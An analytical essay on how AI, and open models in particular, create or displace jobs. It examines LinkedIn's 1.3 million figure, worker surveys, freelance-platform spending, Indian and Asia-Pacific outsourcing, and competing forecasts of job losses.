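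It isn't clear that the 1.3 million new jobs LinkedIn attributes to AI are all jobs. In *AI has already added 1.3 million new jobs, according to LinkedIn data*, the company's chief operating officer, Dan Shapero, describes them as jobs that the global economy added, but LinkedIn also calls them "job opportunities". CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says* gives the company's US figure, 639,000, as a number of job postings. The number of postings can differ widely from the number of jobs, because an employer can advertise the same job twice or recruit fifty annotators with one advertisement.

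LinkedIn does not explain in the report how it reached the total of 1.3 million, but many of its other figures come from members' profiles. Social Media Today reports that LinkedIn's related ranking of fast-growing jobs uses role changes on profiles, including new appointments and updated information. If LinkedIn counted the 1.3 million the same way, a machine-learning engineer who edits a job title to "AI engineer" would add one to the total even though nobody was hired.

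Some of these roles are also older than LinkedIn suggests when it says they did not exist five years ago. The software company Palantir created the forward-deployed engineer in the mid-2000s. By 2016 it had more forward-deployed engineers than ordinary software engineers, according to *Inside the AI Revolution*, an article by LinkUp, a company that collects job postings from employers' websites.

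Even if all 1.3 million jobs are new, the total is small, at one for every 2,800 of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers. In the United States, LinkedIn's figure of 639,000 is about 0.4% of employment.

LinkedIn also claims that AI is creating more jobs than it replaces in the near term, but it gives no number for the jobs replaced. Its evidence is that hiring has not slowed more in the kinds of work most exposed to AI than elsewhere. But hiring varies widely between kinds of work for other reasons. Between October 2019 and October 2025, it rose by 20% in clinical healthcare and fell by 36% in project management. A loss of 1.3 million jobs, or 0.04% of world employment, would be too small to show up in such figures. The comparison is evidence against a collapse in exposed work, but it can't rule out a loss large enough to cancel all the new jobs.

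The University of Maryland's *ChatGPT Fueling AI Job Surge Amid Overall Employment Slowdown* (2025) reports 49,577 US postings for AI jobs in the last quarter of 2024, up from 29,509 two years earlier, while US postings of all kinds fell by 17%. LinkedIn's US figure is much higher, perhaps mainly because it covers a longer period. Twelve quarters at the late-2024 rate would add up to about 595,000 postings, which is close to LinkedIn's figure. Neither count measures how many more people work in AI, because some postings are to replace staff who have left.

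### The data centre figure

LinkedIn describes the 600,000 data centre jobs as "net new". At most, this means data centres gained 600,000 more workers than they lost. The figure doesn't subtract jobs at other companies that the data centres' computers helped eliminate.

The figure also covers more than AI work. Shapero calls these jobs "AI-enabled", but data centres also store photographs, process payments and run ordinary websites. LinkedIn also counts jobs away from the data centres. Technicians make up 12% of recent hires and data centre engineers 9%, and the ten most common roles account for only about 41%.

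The two totals can't be added to get 1.9 million, because one covers about two years and the other covers one. Some jobs may also appear in both. The Agile Brand Guide's *A New World of Work*, which appears to reproduce LinkedIn's announcement, lists data centre technicians among the 1.3 million, but LinkedIn's report excludes them.

### What American workers reported

Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, had YouGov survey 1,250 employed US adults between July 30 and August 4, 2026. In *ChatGPT said you’d lose your jobs right now*, first published in The Conversation, Dixon (2026) reports that about 6% said they had gotten a job since 2023 that did not exist before AI, and about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI in that period. The questions gave examples, such as "AI data labeler" for a new job.

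Dixon gives no margin of error in the article. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share who said yes and *n* is the number of people asked.

| Change since 2023 | Share who said yes | Approximate number of people | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost a job because of AI | 3% | 38 | 2.1–3.9% |
| Landed a job that did not exist before AI | 6% | 75 | 4.7–7.3% |
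| Received a promotion related to AI | 9% | 113 | 7.4–10.6% |

The true margins of error are probably wider, because YouGov surveys people who chose to join its panel and weights their answers to match the working population. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 6% and 3%.

Because so few people said yes, mistaken answers are a bigger worry than chance. If 2% of respondents answered yes by mistake to each question, they would account for a third of the reported new jobs and two thirds of the reported lost ones. On each question, 3% to 4% answered "not sure", about as many as said they had lost a job.

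The 6% is also hard to reconcile with LinkedIn's count. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), a blog post about the survey, cites official figures of 163.2 million people employed in the US in September 2026. Six percent of that is 9.8 million people, about fifteen times LinkedIn's 639,000. LinkedIn's count misses jobs with other titles, and several people may have held the same new job in turn. But a gap this wide suggests that many respondents interpreted the question loosely, for example by counting an old job that now involves AI.

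Workers may not know why they lost a job, either. SmarterArticles cites a Gallup survey from February 2026 in which only 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason. In a July survey by the company ResumeGenius, 53% of laid-off workers believed AI or automation had contributed, but only 22% said their employer had confirmed it. Eastern Eye reports that 4% of workers in Britain told the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, that they had lost a job because of AI. That is close to Dixon's 3%, but both figures depend on guesses about why a job was lost.

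### Who is missing from the survey

Dixon's sample included only people with jobs, so those who said they had lost a job to AI had already found another, and people who were still looking were left out. Subtracting 3% from 6% therefore does not show that AI has created jobs for 3% of workers.

Counting only people in work could understate the share who have lost a job to AI. The US unemployment rate was 4.1% in July 2026, or about 43 unemployed people for every 1,000 in work. If 30 of the 1,000 and 20 of the 43 had lost a job to AI, the true share would be 50 out of 1,043, or about 4.8%, rather than 3%. If all 43 had lost a job to AI, it would be about 7.0%. Some people have also stopped looking for work and so don't count as unemployed. The share of adults in the labour force fell from 62.6% in January 2025 to 61.8% in September 2026, though retirement and study may explain much of that.

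People whom employers never hired are missing for another reason. A graduate might work in a café but would have become a claims handler if insurers had not cut their recruitment. If asked whether they had lost a job to AI, the graduate could truthfully say no, because they never had the job. Including the unemployed would not solve this problem, since applicants rarely know how many vacancies a firm would have offered without AI.

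A new job doesn't necessarily add to employment either. Someone who leaves an accounts department to become an AI compliance specialist counts towards the 6% even if a language model takes over their old job.

Dixon concludes only that AI has not yet brought substantial job losses or gains for these workers. He considers promotion the most important effect so far, and promotions usually change who does a job rather than the number of jobs.

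### Pay and security

The new jobs differ greatly in quality. Forward-deployed engineers need senior programming skills and must be able to deal with customers, and LinkUp describes their pay as "well into six figures". Active US listings that mention the role rose from about 300 in 2022 and 2023 to over 5,000 by early 2026, with almost all the growth in the final year. Employers include Google, Accenture and Palantir.

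Customer service listings fell from nearly 150,000 in early 2022 to between 100,000 and 115,000. Listings for forward-deployed engineers rose by only about a tenth as much. Part of the fall came before ChatGPT, as an unusually strong period of hiring ended, so AI did not cause all of it. LinkUp warns that the growing role does not replace the shrinking ones, because few customer service workers or new graduates could get it.

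Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, identify firms that have adopted generative AI by their advertisements for "GenAI integrators", and find that these firms then employ fewer junior staff than other firms do. Each advertisement adds to the count of new AI jobs, but the firm that placed it is likely to offer fewer jobs to beginners.

AI engineer is the fastest-growing job title among young workers on LinkedIn, and technology and finance companies hire the most AI engineers. Some of the work may be temporary. LinkedIn links the growth in independent consultants to a shift towards self-employment and gig work, and OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and involve more hours.

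Less is known about annotators, the largest group. LinkedIn gives no figures for their pay, hours or contracts, and someone who grades answers for a few hours a week may still list "data annotator" on a profile. Dixon (2025) writes in *working for ai* that the AI industry relies on cheap or free labour. Annotation is easy to divide into small tasks and send to contractors anywhere, and demand for it can stop when a developer finishes a training project.

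Annotators' hours alone could change the total a great deal. If the average annotator worked ten hours a week, the 774,000 would be equivalent to about 194,000 full-time jobs. If half of the other 533,000 were existing posts with new titles, about 267,000 would be new. Together, these assumptions would reduce LinkedIn's 1.3 million to about 460,000 full-time jobs. Both assumptions are invented, but nothing LinkedIn has published rules them out.

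### How many of the jobs depend on open models

Nobody appears to have counted the people who work on open models. A count would have to include staff at Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, at companies that run models for customers, such as Together AI, and at developers such as Mistral and DeepSeek. It would also have to separate out the staff who work on open models at companies like Meta and OpenAI, which release both open and closed ones.

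LinkedIn classified more than 100 technology firms by hand. The median developer of large models had 800 employees, and the median company selling AI tools and platforms, the category closest to independent hosting, had 500. If all 131 sellers on OpenRouter had 500 employees each, they would employ 65,500 people, or 5% of LinkedIn's 1.3 million. This is probably too high for specialist hosts, since the list includes sellers of closed models and many hosts are small start-ups. But it leaves out the engineers who run open models inside hospitals, banks and other firms, and there could be more of them.

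Searching job postings for the name of an open model, or of a program for running one, could help to find those engineers. Searching for the PyTorch library would help little, because developers of closed models use it too. But an employer that lists Llama beside three closed models may be asking only for general experience.

Multiplying the 1.3 million jobs by open models' share of tokens or revenue does not give a reliable estimate of the jobs attributable to them, because the result depends almost entirely on which share one uses. OpenRouter's token share of 21% for the summer of 2025 gives 273,000 jobs, and its peak of 78% in November 2026 gives just over a million. Open models' 4% share of revenue in 2025 gives 52,000. The OpenRouter share changes when programmers on that platform switch models, which does not in itself create or eliminate several hundred thousand jobs.

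Multiplying the number of jobs by open models' share of tokens would be unreliable even with a better-chosen share, because most of the jobs have no fixed relation to tokens. If a closed developer hires 950 annotators and processes 20% of all tokens, and an open one hires 50 and processes the other 80%, this method would attribute 800 of the 1,000 annotator jobs to open models instead of 50. Integration jobs have the same problem, because a system's token use has little to do with how long an engineer needs to set it up.

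Even the 50 annotator jobs may not all be due to openness, because a closed developer might hire some of the same people if the open one did not exist.

### Countries without a leading AI company

If LinkedIn's US and world figures count the same thing, the United States has about half of the new AI jobs, though it has less than 5% of the world's workers. Some of this imbalance probably reflects where people use LinkedIn. Data centre hiring is concentrated too, with the United States, Britain, India, Germany and Brazil accounting for over 80% of the hires LinkedIn recorded.

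Open models give other countries a way to get some of this work. A bank in a country with no leading AI developer can download a model and pay a local company to host it, instead of buying tokens from a company in California. But foreign companies that send work to that country can use the same models, and may send less work as a result.

In an invented country, call centres employ 1,000 people to answer calls for a foreign phone company, and a local bank wants an AI assistant. If only closed models are available, the phone company automates the work of 300 call-centre staff, and the bank needs six people to integrate its assistant. If open models are also available, the bank needs four more people to host the assistant locally, but lower prices lead the phone company to automate the work of ten more call-centre staff.

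| Jobs in the invented country | No AI | Closed models only | Open and closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call centres | 1,000 | 700 | 690 |
| Integration at the bank | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Local hosting | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 706 | 700 |

The country loses 300 jobs to AI, six of them because of openness. If the lower price had not led the phone company to automate more, openness would have added four jobs. A 1% change in the work foreign clients send can therefore affect more jobs than all the local hosting does.

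The country's government can encourage banks and public offices to use models hosted at home, much as France encouraged open source software. But it has no such influence over the foreign phone company, which can use an open model whether or not the country's own firms do. Discouraging open models at home would therefore give up the hosting jobs without protecting the call centres.

### India

India has a lot to gain and a lot to lose because it has many start-ups and a very large outsourcing industry. In a February report with Meta, based on existing literature and interviews, the Linux Foundation (2026) stated that 76% of Indian start-ups use open source AI and that India has the world's fastest annual growth in AI hiring.

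The Foundation also warned that automation could affect 45–69% of jobs in manufacturing, customer service and retail in India by 2030. In its announcement, it described these shifts as "offset" by India's emergence as a centre of AI talent, but did not compare the number of jobs on each side. A high growth rate in AI hiring doesn't show whether the new jobs offset these shifts, because hiring may be growing from a small base.

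Such an offset is doubtful given the numbers involved. The Foundation counts more than 200,000 Indian start-ups, so 76% would be about 152,000. If each created one job because of open models, that would be about 152,000 jobs. This assumption is generous, since many could have used a cheap closed model instead. India's IT industry employs more than five million people, so a 3% fall in its workforce would cancel the entire gain.

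LinkedIn's hiring figures had not shown such a fall by late 2025. Indian members were starting with new employers at a rate 40% higher than before the pandemic, while the US rate was 23% lower. But this measure covers every industry and includes people who change jobs, so it could rise while outsourcing companies shrink. LinkedIn also counted more AI engineers leaving India than arriving in 2024.

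Older evidence suggests that Indian firms' AI vacancies can come at the expense of others, so growth in AI hiring may not be a net gain. Stapleton (2023) presented research on postings from India's largest online jobs platform between 2010 and 2019. When growth in a workplace's AI vacancies rose by 1%, growth in its other vacancies fell by 3.6 percentage points, and growth in the median pay offered for them fell by 2.6 points. The data cover mainly white-collar jobs and predate today's language models, which can do far more of that work.

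Some Indian uses of open models seem hard to replace with closed ones. Caze Labs runs open models locally so that doctors can consult treatment guidelines without sending patients' records elsewhere, and Sarvam AI builds models for Indian languages. Adalat AI uses open source AI to transcribe court proceedings and reduce the backlog of cases. This helps courts with too few typists do more, but some typists may lose work in courts that already have enough. The Foundation gives no staff numbers for any of these projects.

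### The wider Asia-Pacific region

*The Value of Open Source AI for APEC Economies* (Hermansen and Sandberg, 2025), a similar report that Meta commissioned, covers the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose 21 members include the United States, China, Japan and Indonesia. It cites an estimate that adopting AI could raise productivity in some of these economies by up to $3.8 trillion through 2038. The estimate is for AI in general, although Tech Edition's *APEC economies turn to open source AI for sustainable growth* (2025) attributes the whole amount to open source AI. The estimate measures productivity, which can rise while employment falls.

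The report's examples are better evidence for openness than its total. AIM Intelligence, a South Korean company, fine-tunes Llama on Korean text to make AI systems safer and better suited to Korean culture. This work requires people who know the language, so it is likely to stay in Korea. The developer of a closed model could also hire Korean speakers to improve it, but a local company would then depend on the developer deciding that the market was worth the effort.

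Language may also affect productivity. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, estimates that in developing economies, nearly all the value of the time people save with AI comes from a small group of professionals. AI use also spreads more slowly in countries where English is not an official language. Models adapted to local languages could help it spread there, but wider use would extend both the productivity and displacement effects to more workers.

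Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend?*, examined exposure to generative AI in 135 countries with about two thirds of the world's workers. They concluded that developing economies may experience disruption before gains in productivity, because of poor digital infrastructure and differences in the tasks people do. A foreign client can easily use software to replace a call-centre worker, who needs a good connection to do the job. A shopkeeper with an unreliable connection can't easily use the same software to sell more.

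Yan Liu, an economist at the World Bank, wrote in 2025 that AI was raising demand for skilled service jobs but that this opportunity would not last. She noted that 1.2 billion young people in developing countries will reach working age over the next decade, or about 120 million a year. Even if all 1.3 million of the new AI-related jobs that LinkedIn counted over two years had gone to developing countries, there would have been one for every 185 young people reaching working age there over a two-year period.

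### Hiring by the same firms in different countries

In *Generative AI and Firm Hiring Demand* (2026), Faezeh Khosravi and Elaine Liu of Georgia State University studied 77.8 million online job postings from 186 countries between 2021 and mid-2025. They treated each company's hiring in each country separately, giving 37,395 firm-country pairs. They found that firms more exposed to AI reduced the share of vacancies for routine work and moved towards jobs that need communication and judgement.

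LinkUp, which supplied the data, summarises this as a change in what firms hire for more than in how much they hire. But it also reports that, in advanced economies, the probability of an exposed firm advertising any job in a given quarter fell by more than ten percentage points after ChatGPT appeared. For example, a firm that used to advertise in 60 quarters out of 100 would now do so in fewer than 50. Total vacancies could still hold steady if less exposed firms advertised more, but exposed firms seem to have hired substantially less as well as changed what they hire for. Because the figure covers only advanced economies, it does not show whether outsourcing companies in developing countries cut back too.

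*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries to study companies' foreign subsidiaries after the parent company adopted generative AI. Junior staff became a smaller share of the subsidiaries' workforce, mainly because the subsidiaries added senior staff rather than cutting junior jobs. Total employment also appeared to grow modestly.

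This suggests that multinational companies don't simply use AI to bring work home. But when an American company automates and cancels its contract with an independent call centre in Manila or Bangalore, the call centre may lay people off even while the company's own foreign offices grow. Khosravi and Liu, like Chandar and Klein Teeselink, measured exposure to AI or its adoption in general, so the effect of open models on these countries remains unmeasured.

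## The argument that open models mainly displace work

Critics of open release can accept that hosting companies and integrators hire people. They argue that open models remove more work than these firms add, for four reasons:

1. Open models are cheap and come with few restrictions, so they bring automation to more firms.
2. Firms replace paid labour with AI when it saves them money.
3. Hosting, integration and support need few people compared with the work they automate.
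4. AI agents can increasingly do this supporting work too.

If all four hold, employment falls unless lower prices raise demand enough to make up the difference.

### Cheaper models and wider automation

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that rivalled OpenAI's best on important tests at a fraction of the cost, as Lovely describes in *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies*. Commentators soon connected the release with jobs. On January 31, Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Adds Urgency to the AI Job Loss Debate* (2025) argued that if AI was about to get much cheaper, its effect on the economy would become clear sooner (quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Has Rocked the Stock Market*, 2025). Two days later, Australia's ABC News published *DeepSeek's Emergence Signals the Beginning of the Human-Replacing Phase of AI* (2025), which treated economic displacement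 as the immediate danger. In Goldman Sachs' *China's advances could boost AI impact on global GDP*, Joseph Briggs welcomed the same prospect of cheap AI because faster adoption could raise economic growth.

Acemoglu, whose work with Restrepo underlies the standard account of automation, said people downloading DeepSeek's R1 were mostly using it "as a toy." He said he saw no clear path from DeepSeek to revolutionary changes in business (The Star, *Nobel winner says DeepSeek is ‘a toy’ for curious customers*, 2025).

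That objection has since weakened. By June 2026, many US technology firms were turning to DeepSeek because of the cost of American models, according to *Many US tech firms are turning to China's DeepSeek* (Hale, 2026). The consulting firm Accenture had reportedly told senior staff that they had to use AI to be promoted to leadership. It later told many employees to spend no more than $29 a month on Claude, according to *DeepSeek Dials Up the Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic* (Wright, 2026). At the price gap that Demirer and colleagues measured, $29 would buy about ten times as many tokens from an open model. Accenture's limit suggests that price restrains how much AI a large firm uses, but not that heavier use would replace any consultants.

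A better objection now is that tokens are only part of the cost of automating a task. As in the earlier break-even example, a firm also pays for integration and checking, and a cheaper model doesn't necessarily reduce either cost. GeekWire's *The AI white-collar displacement debate* says such obstacles do delay displacement, but predicts that falling costs, including those driven by competition among inference providers, will gradually weaken them.

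The freedom to use an open model for any purpose probably matters less for displacement than its price, because closed developers sell to the same employers. In its stock market registration, Anthropic valued the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion in 2025 and called making them more productive its near-term opportunity. Scherer (2026), in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn’t Nigh*, takes this to mean that the company thinks its technology could do virtually all such work. Open models' fewer restrictions extend automation mainly where a firm can't send its data to an outside developer.

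### What firms spent on freelancers and AI

The most direct evidence that firms replace labour with AI comes from their spending. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) compares what companies paid freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr with what the same companies paid OpenAI and Anthropic. It follows companies that were paying freelance platforms in the first half of 2022, using payment records from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. The records come from Ramp, the spending-management company where Stevens is director of applied sciences.

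The share of spending that went to freelance platforms fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to the two AI companies rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that used the platforms in the spring of 2022 paid them nothing three years later.

To estimate how much of this was substitution, Stevens sorted the firms into four groups by how heavily they had relied on freelance platforms before ChatGPT. Heavy users, who had the most to save, cut platform spending and raised AI spending by more than light users did, as we would expect if AI was replacing freelancers.

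| Earlier reliance on freelance platforms | Change in platforms' share of spending, relative to light users | New AI spending per $1 less on platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | −15 percentage points | $0.03 |
| Second highest | −2 percentage points | $0.30 |

The three-cent figure is rough. The heaviest users' share of spending on AI rose 0.8 percentage points more than the light users', and 0.8 divided by 15 gives about five cents, not three. The 30-cent figure rests on a result that was statistically significant only in the final quarter. Stevens thinks the true ratio lies between three and 30 cents, a tenfold range.

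The method may also exaggerate substitution. A firm could be in the top group because it happened to run a large freelance project in the spring of 2022, and its platform spending would then have dropped even without AI. Stevens reports that this group had spent significantly more on platforms in late 2021, which suggests its spending was already falling before ChatGPT appeared. If half of the 15-point drop had other causes, firms spent twice as much on AI for each dollar of freelance work it replaced as the estimate implies.

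These firms' spending on freelance platforms fell by about half a percentage point of their budgets, while their AI spending rose by more than five times as much, so most of the new AI spending must have gone to something other than replacing freelancers from these platforms. It may have replaced employees or outside agencies, or paid for work that nobody did before. Stevens warns against reading the results as a fall in total employment, since demand for people who deploy and maintain AI could grow faster than AI replaces labour.

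### Writers, translators and programmers

Researchers who study the platforms also find falling demand for work that AI does well. Stevens cites research in which demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation fell by 20–50%, while demand for machine-learning programming and chatbot development held steady or grew. Demand for replaceable skills also moved away from expert workers, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *The winners and losers of generative AI in the freelance job market*.

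A UCLA study of 2.26 million Upwork contracts between January 2021 and March 2026 found a smaller fall, of about 7%, in the categories most exposed to language models. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that in those categories, freelancers' education, job history and ratings became less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rates became more useful. An experienced copywriter may therefore lose work to a cheaper copywriter as well as to a language model.

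Recent counts of postings show steeper falls. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance platforms from 虎嗅网, cites the data company Vollna's finding that Upwork postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories in 2025, including by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Upwork has acknowledged that AI is hitting contracts of $500 or less.

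Programmers' experience has been mixed. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reports Upwork data in which demand for repetitive coding dipped, but freelancers who spent at least a quarter of their time on coding earned 11% more for the same jobs than in November 2022. Much of that gain is inflation if Upwork did not adjust for it. Pay could also have risen for those still working while the number of contracts fell.

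Upwork's finances suggest that new AI work has not yet made up for the losses. The company cut its 2026 revenue forecast from $760–790 million to $730–750 million, assuming "a heightened pace of AI-related automation", according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*. But Upwork was also getting fewer new clients because of changes to Google's search engine, so AI substitution does not explain the whole cut.

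The best counter-evidence is a report that OpenAI and Upwork published together in November 2026. After adjusting for the type of work and the month of posting, they found that fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related projects than for others. AI-related hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days, but their posted hourly rate was only 1.5% higher. These figures come from MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), which notes that they are associations and do not show that AI caused the difference.

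Larger projects don't necessarily mean more work in total. Suppose a client used to post three $500 jobs, for text, pictures and a web page, and now posts one $900 job for someone who can do all three with AI. The average budget rises from $500 to $900, while total spending falls from $1,500 to $900. OpenAI and Upwork found that clients were combining tasks in new ways. A count of all projects and payments would show whether the growing part of the market outweighs the shrinking part.

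Some of the new demand is real. Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, although average revenue per contract fell by 13%. Together, these figures imply that revenue from such work rose by about 65%, but the starting amount is unknown.

OpenAI sells the models and Upwork earns fees from freelance contracts, so both gain if clients and freelancers believe AI expands the market. The 1.5% result is less flattering than Upwork's usual publicity. *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* advertises an hourly premium of more than 40% for AI-related work. Much of that premium probably exists because AI projects are more common in higher-paid kinds of work, a difference the joint report takes into account.

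Freelance platforms are a good place to look for early displacement because a client can stop hiring freelancers without dismissing anyone. For the same reason, freelancers' losses aren't a direct measure of losses among employees. When a marketing manager writes product descriptions with ChatGPT instead of hiring a freelancer, the freelancer loses the whole fee, but the manager still spends some time on the task.

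### How many people the services need

In its simplest form, the claim that hosting, integration and support need few people follows from the firm's decision to automate. Suppose AI replaces *H* hours of work paid at *w* an hour, and running the AI takes *S* hours of supporting work paid at *v*. With computing and other costs *K*, the firm saves money only if

*vS* + *K* < *wH*

and therefore only if *S*/*H* is less than *w*/*v*. If a clerk costs $20 an hour and an engineer $80, automation that saves money needs less than 15 minutes of engineering for each hour of clerical work it replaces. This holds even if outside companies employ the engineers, because the firm pays for them through the price of the service.

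The rule has exceptions. *S* can be larger than *H* if the supporting workers earn less than the people they replace. For example, three hours of annotation at $5 an hour in another country could in principle replace one hour of a clerk's work at $20. Investors can also pay for staff whom customers' fees don't cover, as long as they are willing to fund the losses. And a firm may pay more for a better or faster service.

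The most important objection is that the comparison covers only the work that AI replaces. Under the demand formula, extra sales can make up for that loss, so total employment may not fall even if the ratio of supporting hours to replaced hours is low.

Nobody seems to have measured this ratio for open models. Stevens cannot see what firms spend on engineers and servers to run AI themselves, and these costs could change the result. In Stevens's example, a firm replaces $100,000 of freelance work with $10,000 of AI and saves $90,000. If the firm also needs a quarter of the time of a $200,000-a-year engineer, it saves only $40,000. Headcounts at hosting companies are also missing, and even a complete headcount would cover only the supporting side of the ratio.

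A better study would link invoices to payroll records. For each firm that started using an open model, researchers would record the hours its staff and suppliers spent installing, running and checking the system, and the hours of work the system took over. They would also need to track unfilled posts and cancelled contracts with freelancers and agencies. Comparing these firms with similar ones that bought a closed model would show which changes depended on openness.

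### Agents and the supporting work

Even some of the most specialised jobs around open models may be exposed to automation. Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, writes kernels, the code that makes a model run efficiently on a particular chip, and wrote the main attention kernel for DeepSeek's V4.1 model. *DeepSeek工程师也有AI焦虑* (刘, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Liu expects AI to write kernels as well or better within six months to a year.

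Liu expects to stay employed but to direct agents instead of writing kernels by hand. The engineer would divide up the work, judge the results and take responsibility for the final system. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek engineer's warning suggests AI may reshape, not simply eliminate, technical work* (2026) also distinguishes between changing technical work and eliminating it. But if directing agents takes fewer people than writing kernels did, other engineers may not be able to make the same change.

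AI can also take away the income that supports such jobs, as happened at Tailwind Labs, a small company. It maintains Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for designing web pages, and sells commercial products to the toolkit's users. On January 6, 2026, the company laid off 75% of its engineering team, according to PPC Land's *Tailwind CSS lays off 75% of engineering team as AI impacts revenue*. Its founder, Adam Wathan, disclosed the layoffs while rejecting a volunteer's proposal to make the toolkit's instructions easier for language models to read.

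In comments quoted by Willison (2026), Wathan blames AI. Visits to the toolkit's instructions had fallen by about 40% since early 2023, presumably because developers were letting AI assistants write the code instead of reading the instructions. The instructions were the only way people found the company's paid products, and revenue was down by almost 80% even though the toolkit was more popular than ever.

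The layoffs were smaller than the percentage suggests, because 75% of the team was three people. The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business* reports that three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee remained. The fall in visits can't explain the whole loss of revenue. If visits fell to 60% of their former level and revenue to 20%, revenue per visit fell by two thirds. AI may also have reduced demand for the paid products, or the company may have had other problems. The case also provides little evidence about open models, because Tailwind's software is open regardless of whether its users' AI assistants are.

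In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) model what would happen if this pattern spread. "Vibe coding" means having an AI agent build software, including choosing and combining open source packages, with little or no manual programming. In the model, a developer pays to create a package, finds out how good it is, and releases it only if the expected reward covers the cost of publishing and maintaining it. The reward comes only from users who deal with the project directly, for example by reading its instructions or reporting faults, and not from those who use it through an agent.

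Agents therefore encourage developers to start projects by making software cheaper to write, but discourage them by cutting the income from each user. In the paper's main example, 70% of use goes through agents, so income per user falls by 70%. The cost of writing software falls by about 12%, which would offset only an 11% fall in income. The number of shared packages drops by 70%. With the paper's preferred values for the other parameters, its formulas imply that users' benefit from open source software falls by about 36%, even though each package is easier to use.

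These results depend heavily on assuming that income comes only from direct contact with users. If agent users bring in nothing, projects can keep going at the old rate only if at least 84% of their income comes from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as company contracts or grants. Koren and colleagues say that available funding often falls well short of this. But they leave enterprise software out of the model, and cite an estimate that large enterprises accounted for over 69% of the market for open source services in 2022. A company like Red Hat, which sells support by contract, could therefore lose much less than Tailwind did.

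In the short run, the model predicts that more developers will start projects and the quality of shared software will rise, as long as only professional developers use agents and other users still deal with projects directly. The model counts projects instead of paid jobs, so it can't show how many maintainers would lose their income.

Koren and colleagues propose that AI platforms share subscription revenue with maintainers according to how often agents use their packages. This would be harder to do with open models, because a firm that runs one on its own computers has no platform to meter its use. Openness itself could hurt jobs around open source software in this way, though no such scheme yet exists for closed models either.

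Demand for integration work has meanwhile been growing. Stiles's *Demand for AI Freelance Skills More Than Doubles* reports that the number of Upwork clients hiring freelancers for AI-related work rose by 109% in a year, led by video and integration. Demand can grow faster than productivity, as in Bessen's figures for software developers, so agents' ability to do the work doesn't by itself determine how many people it will employ.

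### Forecasts of wider job losses

The best-known forecast of mass displacement comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models. In May 2025 he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces how his position has shifted since. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people would expand the remaining 10% and become far more productive. A month later he said that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

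Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, gave a calmer assessment that July. US unemployment was 4.2% in June, and it had not risen more among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with Claude than among other workers. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. No occupation in the O*NET catalogue had all its tasks handled by Claude, and people still had to direct it and catch its mistakes on complex work.

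McCrory's evidence counts against the idea that AI was already replacing office workers on a large scale, but it doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, which runs until 2030. The evidence is weakest for the group Amodei singled out. Official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so McCrory's evidence misses graduates whom firms never hired, as Dixon's survey does.

Also in July, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence open letter organised by Stanford University's digital economy lab. According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), the signatories write that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could bring large-scale job displacement as well as major gains in living standards. They call for institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. The letter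 shows that many prominent economists take the risk of displacement seriously, but the signatories don't estimate its probability or the number of jobs affected.

Scherer argues that there is no evidence that AI is replacing large numbers of knowledge workers, or that it can. In response to the payroll evidence on young workers, he attributes the decline in junior programming jobs to a labour market that began cooling before ChatGPT.

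All these forecasts and replies concern AI in general. Makers of open models have raised similar worries. *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* (Thorbecke, 2025) reports that a DeepSeek representative spoke publicly in November 2025 about AI's "dangerous" effects on society. Although DeepSeek publishes its model weights, this warning was also about AI in general rather than open models in particular.

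### Whether closed models would have displaced the same work

To attribute the displacement to openness, critics have to show that closed models would not have displaced the same work, but most of their evidence suggests otherwise. Stevens counted only payments to OpenAI and Anthropic, so closed models account for most of the substitution in those records. The fall in freelance demand followed the release of ChatGPT, also a closed product, and much of it came before open models overtook closed ones on OpenRouter. Tailwind's troubles also began while closed assistants dominated.

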